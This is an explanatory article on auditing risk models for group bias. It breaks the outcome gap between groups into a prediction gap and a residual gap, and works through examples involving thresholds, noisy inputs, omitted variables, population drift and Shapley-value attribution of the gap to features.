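# Prediction gaps and residual gaps: splitting a group disparity when auditing a risk model for bias

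## What are the prediction part and the residual part of a group disparity?

A risk model is a rule or algorithm that predicts an outcome for a person, such as rearrest, illness or default on a loan. Judges use risk models when deciding whom to release before trial, doctors when choosing treatments, and banks when deciding who gets credit. Some are short checklists that a clerk can add up by hand, and others are machine-learning programs that detect patterns in large files of past cases. As their use has spread, academics, policymakers and journalists have worried that the models reproduce human biases in the data, and much research now goes into auditing them. An audit for bias checks whether a model works differently for groups that differ in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex whose influence the audit examines.

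Many audits begin by comparing the groups' average scores. A difference in scores may match a real difference in how often the predicted event happens in the two groups, or it may be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. Auditors need recorded outcomes to tell which. With those, they can split the difference between the groups' average outcomes exactly into a prediction part, which is the difference between the average predictions, and a residual part, which is the remainder. The two parts can have opposite signs, so two auditors who each look at only one of them may reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

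### The identity

Y is the outcome later recorded for a person, which machine-learning papers also call the label. For a yes-or-no event such as rearrest, Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average of Y in a group is then the share of the group that had the event, called the group's base rate. P is the model's prediction, and the residual is the observed outcome minus the prediction, Y − P.

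Someone with a predicted risk of 0.6 who has a new arrest gets a residual of +0.4, and someone with the same prediction who has none gets −0.6. Residuals are more informative when averaged over many people, because a predicted probability strictly between 0 and 1 always differs from a yes-or-no outcome. A negative average means the model over-predicted risk for those people, and a positive average means it under-predicted. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, use the same convention for clinical risk models.

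Who is worse off depends on what follows from a high score, so the sign alone doesn't show it. A defendant can lose his freedom because his risk was over-predicted. In medicine, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Calibration*, overestimated risk leads to overtreatment and underestimated risk to undertreatment. Either may harm the patient.

Now take two groups, A and B. The outcome gap is the average outcome in A minus the average outcome in B. The prediction gap and the residual gap are the same subtraction for predictions and for residuals. The three are tied together:

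outcome gap = prediction gap + residual gap

For each person, Y = P + (Y − P). The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so in each group the average outcome equals the average prediction plus the average residual. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's proves the identity.

Those steps don't depend on how the model works, how accurate it is, or whether it uses the protected attribute. A perfect model has residuals of zero, so its prediction gap equals the outcome gap. A model that gives everyone the same number has no prediction gap, so its residual gap equals the outcome gap. The identity would hold even if the predictions were random numbers. The only requirement is that all the averages cover the same people, so an auditor who lacks outcomes for some people has to leave out their predictions too. Because the identity is plain arithmetic, it can't fail, but it also gives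 no information about causes.

### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and the outcome is a new arrest within two years. The model uses only the number of prior arrests. It predicts 0.6 for people with many priors and 0.2 for people with few. Group A has 60 people with many priors, and group B has 40.

| Group and priors | People | Prediction | Observed rate | New arrests |
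|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, many | 60 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 |
| A, few | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 |
| B, many | 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 24 |
| B, few | 60 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12 |

The model is right on average in three of the four rows. For people in A with many priors, it predicted that six in ten would have a new arrest, but only half did. Averaging over each group gives the three gaps.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
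|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.44 | 0.36 | +0.08 |
| Average residual | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Average outcome (base rate) | 0.38 | 0.36 | +0.02 |

Group A has two more new arrests per hundred people than group B, but the model predicted eight more. It predicted 44 per hundred in A, where 38 occurred, and 36 per hundred in B, where 36 occurred. The residual gap of −0.06 corrects the prediction gap of 0.08 to the actual gap of 0.02. Swapping the two groups would only flip the signs of all three gaps.

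Opposite signs like these also occur in real data. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, report that Black defendants in a Florida data set had higher average COMPAS predictions than White defendants, but lower average residuals.

### Which scale the prediction is on

So far the prediction has been a probability, which makes the residual easy to interpret, but many tools produce something else. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give the example of a risk decile from 1 to 10. They also note that decisions are commonly made by applying a fixed threshold to a score, which turns the prediction into a 1 or 0.

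The split depends heavily on the choice of scale. The version below repeats the example with the same people and outcomes, and changes only the numbers that the model assigns to "many priors" and "few priors".

| Prediction for many and few priors | Prediction gap | Residual gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, 0.6 and 0.2 | +0.08 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Points, 9 and 2 | +1.40 | −1.38 | +0.02 |
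| Points converted to observed rates, 0.54 and 0.20 | +0.068 | −0.048 | +0.02 |
| Yes-or-no calls, 1 and 0 | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.02 |

The share of people with many priors is 0.20 higher in A than in B, and in every row the prediction gap is 0.20 times the distance between the two predictions. Moving the predictions further apart therefore widens the prediction gap, and because the total stays at 0.02, the residual gap falls by the same amount.

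The identity still holds in the points version, but the residuals mean nothing. A person with 9 points and a new arrest has a residual of 1 − 9 = −8, which looks like gross over-prediction but only reflects a mismatch in units. To get meaningful residuals, an auditor needs to put the points score on the same scale as the outcome first. One way is to replace each points value with the rate of new arrests among everyone who received it. Of the 100 people with many priors across both groups, 54 have a new arrest, so 9 points becomes 0.54. This is sensible, but it changes what the audit measures. The converted score is right on average for the pooled groups, so the residuals no longer show any overall over-prediction, only the difference between the groups. The average residual is now −0.024 in A and +0.024 in B. Auditors who convert scores should state how they did so.

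Yes-or-no calls are on the same scale as the outcome, so each residual is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a missed case and 0 for a correct call. But a 60% risk and a certainty both become a call of 1, and in the example this loss of detail more than doubles the prediction gap.

### Where the two gaps sit among fairness measures

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sorts them into three families. Tests in the first family check whether predictions are unrelated to group membership. Tests in the second check this only among people who had the same outcome, and tests in the third check whether people with the same score have the same outcomes regardless of group. The prediction gap belongs with the first family and the residual gap with the third.

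When the prediction gap is zero, the groups have equal average predictions, which is the simplest form of demographic parity, also called statistical parity. This is the usual definition for yes-or-no predictions, where the average is the share of people who get a 1. For scores, the strict definition requires more. *Fair Regression* (2019) defines statistical parity as a prediction that is independent of the protected attribute, so the whole distribution of scores has to match between groups. If everyone in one group scores 0.4 and the other group is split evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, the averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.5 flags nobody in the first group and half of the second. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats the difference in average predictions as a common relaxation of parity.

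The residual gap has been used as a fairness measure for some time, though less prominently. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) lists it as "balanced residuals", and the formula is the same as the one used here if A is the protected group. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) mentions earlier work that paired it with equal means, as a version of statistical parity for numerical predictions.

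To see how it relates to calibration, start from the full requirement. Calibration within groups, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, means that among the people in a group who get a given score, the share who have the outcome equals that score. Group B in the example passes at both scores. Group A passes at 0.2 and fails at 0.6, where the observed rate is 0.5. (Corbett-Davies and Goel use "calibration" for a looser condition, that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group, whatever the score's numerical value. A points score can meet that one.)

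If a model is calibrated at every score for a group, its average prediction for that group equals the group's base rate, and the average residual is zero. When this is true of both groups, the residual gap is zero and the prediction gap equals the difference in base rates. The model can then give both groups the same average prediction only if their base rates are equal.

The reasoning doesn't run backwards. Take two new groups, C and D, each with 50 people scored 0.6 and 50 scored 0.2.

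| | Rate among those scored 0.6 | Rate among those scored 0.2 | Average prediction | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Group D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In C the model under-predicts by 0.1 at the high score and over-predicts by 0.1 at the low one. In D it does the reverse. The errors cancel inside each group, so the average residuals and all three gaps are zero. Yet a score of 0.6 goes with a 70% risk in C and a 50% risk in D, so a judge who relied on it would treat people with quite different risks alike. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) warns about this kind of cancellation, where a model underestimates risk at some scores and overestimates it at others. A plot of predicted against observed risk makes the pattern easy to see, but a summary number can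 easily hide it.

A zero average residual in each group is the weakest form of calibration within groups. Medical statisticians call the comparison of average prediction with event rate "mean calibration", and the 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues puts it first among four increasingly strict levels. Statisticians often report it as the ratio of observed to expected events, which in the running example is 38/44, or 0.86, for group A and exactly 1 for group B. Computer scientists call being right on average in every group "multiaccuracy". *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) places it on the "lowest rung" of a ladder that has calibration in every group at the top. A residual gap of zero is an even weaker condition, because a model that over-predicts by 0.06 in both groups still meets it.

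Error rates are a third kind of measure, and neither the prediction gap nor the residual gap determines them. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it did not flag. With a threshold of 0.5, the model in the running example flags everyone with many priors. That includes 30 of the 62 people in A who had no new arrest, a false positive rate of 48%, compared with 16 of 64, or 25%, in B. The false negative rate, however, is lower in A (21%) than in B (33%).

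For yes-or-no predictions, a group's average residual is its number of missed cases minus its number of false alarms, divided by its size. In group A this is (8 − 30)/100, or −0.22. But a group with 30 misses and 30 false alarms has the same average residual as a group with no errors, so an auditor who cares about error rates has to count misses and false alarms separately. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the idea of error rates to scores without a threshold by comparing average scores among people who had the same outcome. In the running example, people with no new arrest had an average score of 0.39 in A and 0.30 in B.

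## Why can the two gaps point in opposite directions?

The residual gap equals the outcome gap minus the prediction gap, so its sign depends on which of those two is larger. Suppose group A has the higher base rate. If the prediction gap is larger than the outcome gap, the prediction gap is positive and the residual gap is negative. In the running example, the model predicted a difference of 0.08 and the real difference was 0.02, so the residual gap was -0.06. If the model predicts a difference in the right direction but too small, the prediction gap and the residual gap are both positive. If it predicts the difference exactly, the residual gap is zero.

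The signs also differ when a model gives the group with the higher base rate the lower average prediction. Here are the possible cases for an outcome gap of 0.10.

| What the model does with the difference | Prediction gap | Residual gap | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates it | +0.15 | −0.05 | Opposite |
| Matches it | +0.10 | 0 | No residual gap |
| Understates it | +0.06 | +0.04 | Same |
| Reverses it | −0.02 | +0.12 | Opposite |

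If the base rates are equal, any prediction gap comes with a residual gap of the same size and the opposite sign.

Some researchers call the same quantity "bias amplification". *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English language learners, subtracts the labeled data's gap in high scores from the gap a model produces. The result is the residual gap with its sign flipped, so when a model amplifies a difference in the labels, its prediction gap and residual gap have opposite signs.

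Models exaggerate or understate group differences for several unrelated reasons. One of them can operate even when the underlying score is faultless.

### Cutting a calibrated score

The next example isolates the effect of a threshold, using two new groups and a score that is calibrated in both. Half of group A scores 0.3 and half scores 0.6. In group B, 80% score 0.3 and 20% score 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
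|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.36 | +0.09 |
| Average outcome | 0.45 | 0.36 | +0.09 |
| Average call, threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| Average residual of the calls | −0.05 | +0.16 | −0.21 |

Before the cut, the score gap matches the outcome gap, so there is no residual gap. After the cut, the calls slightly over-predict in A, with 50 positive calls per hundred people against 45 outcomes, and greatly under-predict in B, with 20 against 36. An auditor who saw only the calls would find a large prediction gap and a large residual gap of the opposite sign, and might conclude the underlying score was biased against A.

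The two gaps can point in opposite directions because the threshold rounds each score to 0 or 1. Rounding a score of 0.6 up to 1 adds 0.4, and rounding a score of 0.3 down to 0 subtracts 0.3. More people in A get rounded up, so rounding raises A's average by 0.05 and lowers B's by 0.16. The difference of 0.21 is the part of the call gap that wasn't in the scores.

In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) generalized this. They consider the best possible yes-or-no prediction, which thresholds the true probability at one half. Part of its gap between groups comes from the outcome, and the rest comes from rounding. In the example above, 0.30 = 0.09 + 0.21. If a score is right on average in each group, its residuals average zero in each group, so the residual gap of the calls is the rounding part with a minus sign.

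In their example, a company used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. It trains a model on those decisions with gender as the only input. The best scores are then 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a threshold of 0.5, the company hires every man and no woman. Rounding the scores has widened the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

Plecko and Bareinboim also divide both parts among three causal routes from the protected attribute to the prediction: a direct route, a route through intermediate variables such as education, and a route through background variables that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it. Under an assumed causal diagram with no hidden common causes beyond those it allows, the score's contribution along each route equals the attribute's effect on the real outcome along that route. They applied the method to intensive-care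 records from a Boston hospital, using a rule that picks the riskier half of patients for closer care. The direct route lowered Black patients' chance of selection, and the other two raised it. Rounding strengthened the effect along all three routes.

Rounding can also shrink a gap. If the threshold in the table were 0.2, everyone in both groups would get a call of 1. The call gap would be zero, and the whole outcome gap of 0.09 would appear in the residuals. The same would happen with a threshold of 0.7, which nobody reaches. So the sign and size of the residual gap depend on the choice of threshold, even when the score and the people stay the same.

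A positive call in this example still means the same thing in both groups. In each group, 60% of the people with a positive call have the outcome, as do 30% of the others. Statisticians call this predictive parity. An auditor could therefore remove the residual gap by replacing the calls of 1 and 0 with 0.6 and 0.3. That works only because there are two scores, one on each side of the threshold. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, stress that a single threshold generally breaks predictive parity even if the scores are the true probabilities. If people with a score of 0.9 also made up half of A's positive calls and none of B's, a positive call would mean a 75% risk in A and a 60% risk in B. Benger and Ligett give an algorithm that restores parity with the least loss of accuracy, but it requires each person's group and may decide some cases at random.

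*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) computes COMPAS residuals from yes-or-no predictions, so thresholding may explain some of the lower residuals it reports for Black defendants.

### Noisy inputs

Random errors in a model's inputs, by contrast, make the model understate group differences, which gives the two gaps the same sign. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) proves this for linear regression under conditions that seem favorable to fairness: the outcome is recorded correctly, the same relationship holds in both groups, the data are unlimited, and everyone's inputs contain the same amount of noise.

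Suppose each person has a true risk, but the model only receives a noisy measurement of it. Groups A and B are equally large, with average true risks of 0.5 and 0.3, so the overall average is 0.4. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model, picks the line with the smallest total of squared residuals. Some of the variation in the measurements is only noise and tells the model nothing about risk, so the best line is flatter than the true one. Its slope is multiplied by a shrinkage factor:

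shrinkage factor = variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

Suppose the true risks have a variance of 0.025 within each group. The difference between the group averages adds 0.010, for a total of 0.035. If the measurement noise has a variance of 0.015, the shrinkage factor is 0.035/0.050, or 0.7. Each person's prediction is then only 70% of the way from the overall average of 0.4 to their measurement. Noise cancels out over a whole group, so each group's average prediction is also 70% of the way from 0.4 to the group's true average risk.

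| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Average prediction | 0.47 | 0.33 | +0.14 |
| Average residual | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.06 |

The model under-predicts for the riskier group and over-predicts for the safer one. With a single input, the prediction gap is the outcome gap times the shrinkage factor, and the residual gap is the rest of the outcome gap. Noise of this kind can't give the two gaps opposite signs by itself.

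The error can be larger in one group than in the other. In Khani and Liang's example, one group's outcomes average 4 and the other's average 1, and the lower-scoring group is twice as big. The overall average is therefore 2, which is closer to the bigger group's average. With a shrinkage factor of 8/11, the model under-predicts by about 0.55 in the smaller group and over-predicts by about 0.27 in the bigger one.

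Khani and Liang then added noise to real data on crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary school students' grades. Without group membership among the inputs, the residual gap grew with the noise in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, who had similar average inputs. Since the theory already assumes unlimited data, more records of the same quality wouldn't help. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the inputs repeatedly to estimate the noise and correct for it. Better measurement would also improve accuracy, which Elzayn and Goldin (2026) connect to fairness through a different identity in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*.

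Psychologists who study testing call a version of this Kelley's paradox. Suppose two children get the same score on a test, but one comes from a group with higher average ability. That child probably had worse luck than the other and will probably do better on a second test. The two children therefore have different expected abilities despite their identical scores, even though the test is equally noisy for everyone.

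The same calculation works for risk. Take one person from A and one from B, each with a measured risk of 0.4. This is below A's average, so the measurement for the person from A is more likely to be too low than too high, while the reverse is true for the person from B, whose measurement is above the group's average. Within each group, 62.5% of the variation is real (0.025/0.040), so the best estimate lies 62.5% of the way from the group's average to the measurement. That gives about 0.44 for the person from A and 0.36 for the person from B, but the pooled model predicts 0.40 for both.

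### A feature that predicts less strongly in one group

In the running example, prior arrests are a weaker sign of risk in group A than in group B, even though nothing is measured with random error. Having many priors raises the rate of new arrests by 0.3 in A and 0.4 in B, but the model adds 0.4 to the predicted rate in both groups.

The model's predictions match group B perfectly, but refitting it to both groups together would not close the residual gap, because one number can't be right for two groups with different rates. The refit would produce the same pooled rates as the earlier conversion of points, which only shrank the gap to −0.048.

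The sign of the residual gap depends on which group the feature predicts better. If people in A with many priors had an outcome rate of 0.7, the original model would under-predict for them. The outcome gap would be 0.14 and the prediction gap would still be 0.08, so the residual gap would be +0.06.

Policing is one reason a feature might carry different information in different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a Black and a White defendant who have made the same number of drug sales and pose the same risk. Police are more likely to arrest Black people for drug crimes, so the Black defendant probably has more drug arrests on record, and a model that counts arrests will rate him as riskier. If the model could use race, it could learn to give drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that this requires the outcome to be recorded accurately. The relationship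 between a feature and an outcome can also differ between groups when every record is correct, as they note for men and women with similar criminal histories.

### Omitted variables

A treatment program could also explain the numbers in the running example. Suppose the program cuts the risk of people with many priors from 0.6 to 0.4, and half of the 60 people in A with many priors attended it, but nobody in B did. The 30 who attended would have 12 new arrests and the other 30 would have 18. That is 30 arrests among 60 people, which matches the observed rate of 0.5.

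In this version, prior arrests mean the same thing in both groups, and the model is wrong because it leaves out the program. Including the program would lower the average prediction in A to 0.38 and remove the residual gap. An auditor who has only the predictions, priors and outcomes can't distinguish this explanation from the one about a weaker feature, because the data are identical.

An omitted variable's effect on the residual gap equals its effect on the outcome times how much more common it is in group A than expected from the model's inputs. In the example, the program changes risk by −0.2 and attendance is 30 percentage points higher in A, so the residual gap is −0.2 × 0.30 = −0.06. Refitting the model to both groups shrinks the gap slightly because the prediction for people with many priors then includes part of the program's effect.

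An omitted variable can shift the residual gap in either direction. If the group with higher predictions has more of an omitted protective factor, the two gaps tend to have opposite signs, while an omitted risk factor that is more common in that group tends to give them the same sign. Gender is a well-documented example of an omitted risk factor. In many US jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a gender-neutral score overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that among people in Broward County, Florida, with a COMPAS score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Wisconsin is one of several jurisdictions that use gender-specific tools for this reason. If men also have longer records on average, both the prediction gap and the residual gap between men and women are positive.

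Khani and Liang treat a missing variable as one measured with infinite noise variance. If the missing variable was the model's only input, the shrinkage factor falls to zero, so everyone gets the same prediction and the residual gap equals the whole outcome gap. If the model has other inputs, the effect on the gaps is harder to predict, because those inputs partly substitute for the missing one and may do so better in one group than in the other.

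### Adding a group indicator

A developer might try to solve these problems by including group membership as an input. With least squares, this always makes each group's average residual exactly zero on the training data.

This is because a group indicator lets the model raise or lower all predictions for a group by the same amount. Suppose the residuals of n people in group A average r. Adding r to each of their predictions reduces the sum of squared residuals by n × r². Least squares minimizes that sum, so r must already be zero. The same argument applies to group B. Ordinary logistic regression with a group indicator, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, also makes the average residual zero in each group.

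Here is the running example refitted by least squares, with priors and group membership as inputs.

| Group and priors | People | Prediction | Observed rate | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, many | 60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| A, few | 40 | 0.17 | 0.20 | +0.03 |
| B, many | 40 | 0.57 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| B, few | 60 | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

The average prediction is now 0.38 in A and 0.36 in B, the same as the base rates, so the prediction gap is 0.02 and the residual gap is zero. The prediction in every row is still slightly wrong, but the errors cancel within each group. The model still adds the same amount, now 0.35, for many priors in both groups, and it offsets this by predicting 0.05 less for everyone in A. An auditor learns nothing about the quality of such a model from a zero residual gap on its training data, because the fitting method guarantees it.

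The guarantee doesn't extend to new people, because the model learned a fixed adjustment for each group that was right for the averages at the time of training. In the noisy-measurement example, the best estimates for two people with the same measurement differed by 0.075 depending on their group, so a model with a group indicator learns to add 0.075 for members of A. If the groups' true average risks later become equal, the model still adds 0.075 for A, so the prediction gap is +0.075, the outcome gap is zero and the residual gap is −0.075. The model without the indicator had a residual gap of +0.06 on the old data but has none on the new data.

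Khani and Liang show that this holds generally for their linear setup. When the model includes a group indicator, the residual gap on new data is proportional to how much the difference between the groups' averages has changed since training. Retraining removes the gap only gradually. If a developer adds four batches of data from the new population to one batch from the old, roughly a fifth of the gap remains.

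### A model trained on another population or period

A model can become inaccurate because the outcome has become rarer or more common, even if the groups' characteristics haven't changed. Without the threshold, the calibrated score from the threshold example averaged 0.45 in A and 0.36 in B.

| What happens to outcome rates | Outcome gap | Prediction gap | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.090 | +0.09 | 0 |
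| They halve in both groups | +0.045 | +0.09 | −0.045 |
| They rise by half in both groups | +0.135 | +0.09 | +0.045 |
| They fall by 0.1 in both groups | +0.090 | +0.09 | 0 |

If crime falls by the same proportion for everyone, that is enough to give the two gaps opposite signs, because the model then over-predicts for both groups, but by more for the group with higher predictions.

Arrest rates have in fact fallen that sharply. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, followed 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to those born in the mid-1990s. To check calibration, they regressed actual arrests on predicted probabilities. A slope of 1 means predictions match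 arrests on average, and a slope of 0.5 means predictions are about twice as high as they should be. A logistic regression with a few classic risk factors had a slope of 0.97 for the older group and 0.53 for the younger one, so it over-predicted the younger group's arrests by about 89%.

This model included race, and for the older cohort its slopes were between 0.95 and 1 in each of the three racial and ethnic groups studied. For the younger cohort they ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, so the model over-predicted arrests in every group, though by different amounts. If two groups both had an average prediction of 0.40, slopes of 0.45 and 0.60 would correspond to roughly 18 and 24 arrests per hundred people. An audit would find a residual gap of about 0.06 between them but no prediction gap. The sample is fairly small, so the exact differences between groups are less certain than the overall over-prediction.

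The relationship between the risk factors and arrest had also changed, so lowering everyone's score wouldn't have fixed the models. Having a first-generation immigrant as a caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort but a higher risk in the younger one. Having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor. Montana and colleagues got nearly the same results when they left out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police discretion. Including arrests at 17 or 18 as a predictor of later arrests reduced the over-prediction but didn't eliminate it.

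They recommend updating tools often, and note that many go ten or even fifteen years without an update. Until 2020, New York City used a pretrial tool developed in 2003. Moving a tool to a different place carries a similar risk. The Ohio Risk Assessment System, which Corbett-Davies and Goel give as an example, was built on 452 defendants in Ohio and later spread to courts across the country. The Public Safety Assessment, a newer tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, which makes it more representative. But they warn that a tool can fail even where its training data came from, because courts often adopt one as part of a bail reform that changes which defendants come before a judge.

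## How is the gap in predictions attributed to input features?

The prediction gap of +0.08 in the running example comes from prior arrests, because they are the model's only input and more people in group A have many of them. Other models use dozens of inputs that overlap and interact, so auditors need a rule for dividing a gap among features. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way for cooperating players to split their joint earnings.

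### The Shapley value

For a risk model, the players are the features and the earnings are the prediction. The first step is to give each set of features a value, which is the average prediction for a person when an observer knows only those features.

Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for people who are young and have many priors, and 0.2 for everyone else. Half the population is young, half has many priors, and age and priors are unrelated. These are the values for a young person with many priors:

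| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Priors | 0.40 |
| Age | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The prediction for this person is 0.30 above average. If the observer learns about the priors first, the priors add 0.10 and age then adds 0.20. In the opposite order, age adds 0.10 and the priors add 0.20. Neither order is more justified than the other, so each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.15 for both features.

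With n features, the attribution to feature i is:

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the value of the set S, and |S| is the number of features in it. The last bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The fraction before it is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both of the other features.

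Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists the four requirements, or axioms, that only this formula satisfies:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if an amount is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two.

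A fairness audit relies mainly on efficiency and additivity. Efficiency guarantees that the attributions add up to the whole gap. Additivity lets an auditor attribute each person's prediction separately and average the results, which gives the same answer as attributing the average prediction directly.

Computing the attributions exactly takes a lot of time, since 20 features already form more than a million sets. SHAP, a free software package based on a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, made fast approximations widely available.

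### From one person to two groups

By efficiency, each person's prediction equals the overall average prediction plus that person's attributions. To get from people to groups, average both sides of this equation within group A, do the same within group B, and subtract. The overall average cancels, which leaves:

prediction gap = sum over features of (average attribution in A − average attribution in B)

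The amount in parentheses is the feature's share of the gap. It can be negative, in which case the feature narrows the gap.

Lundberg proposed this use of Shapley values in a 2020 workshop paper. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in the SHAP package's documentation, applies it to 10,000 simulated loan applicants. Four hidden qualities, such as income stability and spending restraint, determine who defaults. The model receives only imperfect measures of them: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. True default risk doesn't depend on sex, so any gap between women and men comes from a fault deliberately built into the data.

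| Fault in the data | Women's average predicted risk, compared with men's | Features with a clear share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | None |
| Women's income under-reported | Higher | Reported income |
| Women's late payments under-recorded | Lower | Late payments |
| Women's defaults under-recorded | Same | None |
| Women's defaults under-recorded, and the model also gets a shopping score related to sex | Lower | Shopping score |
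| As in the row above, and women's job history under-recorded | Same | Shopping score and job history, with opposite signs |

The method works well for errors in a single input. It also finds the two faults in the last row, which cancel out in the total, so an auditor who compared only average predictions would have missed both.

Errors in the label are harder to find. In the fourth row, women's recorded default rate is 30% instead of the true 40%. Neither the gap nor any share shows a problem, because none of the four inputs indicates sex. The model predicts about 35% for both sexes, so the residual gap between women and men is about −0.10, which would reveal that something is wrong. But an auditor who trusted the records would conclude that the model over-predicts for women, when it actually under-predicts for both sexes.

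Once the model has the shopping score, it can learn the false difference, and the resulting gap is attributed to the score even though the score contains no sex-specific error. To fix this, the tutorial adds sex as an input. The shopping score's share of the gap then moves to sex while job history's share stays the same, which separates the label error from the input error. This diagnosis relies on knowing that the sexes are equally risky. If women really defaulted less often than their other inputs suggest, that difference would also be attributed to sex.

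SHAP's tutorial states that the shares also can't distinguish a real difference in an input from a reporting error. In the simulation, reported income would account for the gap whether women truly earned less or their income was under-reported. The remedies differ because correcting a reporting error makes the model more accurate and more equal, while a real difference in income leaves nothing in the data to correct.

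### Filling in the hidden features

The definition doesn't yet specify how to fill in the features that the observer doesn't know. A model needs a complete record to make a prediction, so the auditor has to decide what to put in their place, and there are two common ways to do this.

One way to fill in the hidden features is to draw them from the whole population, independently of the known ones. Researchers call this the marginal or interventional method, and the tutorial's simulations use it. The conditional or observational method instead draws the hidden features only from people who match the person on the known ones. The two methods give the same result if the features are unrelated to each other.

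In the running example they disagree. Let A and B be two racial groups, and include race among the features even though the model never reads it. Here are the values for a person in group A with many priors:

| Known features | Independent fill-in | Conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Priors | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Race | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two fill-in methods differ only in the third row. Independent fill-in combines this person's race with priors from the whole population, and the average prediction stays at 0.40. Conditional fill-in takes priors only from people in group A, whose average prediction is 0.44.

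Independent fill-in therefore gives this person's priors +0.20 and race nothing. With conditional fill-in, race adds 0.04 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets +0.02 and priors get +0.18. Repeating this for everyone and subtracting the group averages gives the shares of the gap:

| Method | Priors | Race | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
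| Conditional | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

For a linear model, the independent method calculates a feature's attribution by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between the person's value and the average value (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). The feature's share of the gap is then its coefficient times the difference between the group averages. For priors in the running example, this share is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

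The conditional result is an even split because either feature alone reproduces the whole gap. The priors alone determine the prediction, and race alone gives an expected prediction of 0.44 in A and 0.36 in B. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets the full 0.08, and the other gets zero.

### Should an unused feature get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a mistake to credit race. Their example is a model that copies its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs always have the same value, so conditioning still credits the second. They argue that an attribution should measure how the output changes when someone changes an input, and changing an input that the model ignores does not change the output. Race may be linked to arrests in the world, but only the priors affect the model's score. An auditor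 who changes one input and leaves the others alone is using independent fill-in.

Rozenfeld adds that conditioning treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. With two features, the conditional attribution is the average of the results under two opposite causal assumptions. In the running example, the whole +0.08 is attributed to race if race determines priors, and to priors if priors determine race. Half of the calculation therefore rests on an impossible assumption, since an arrest doesn't change anyone's race.

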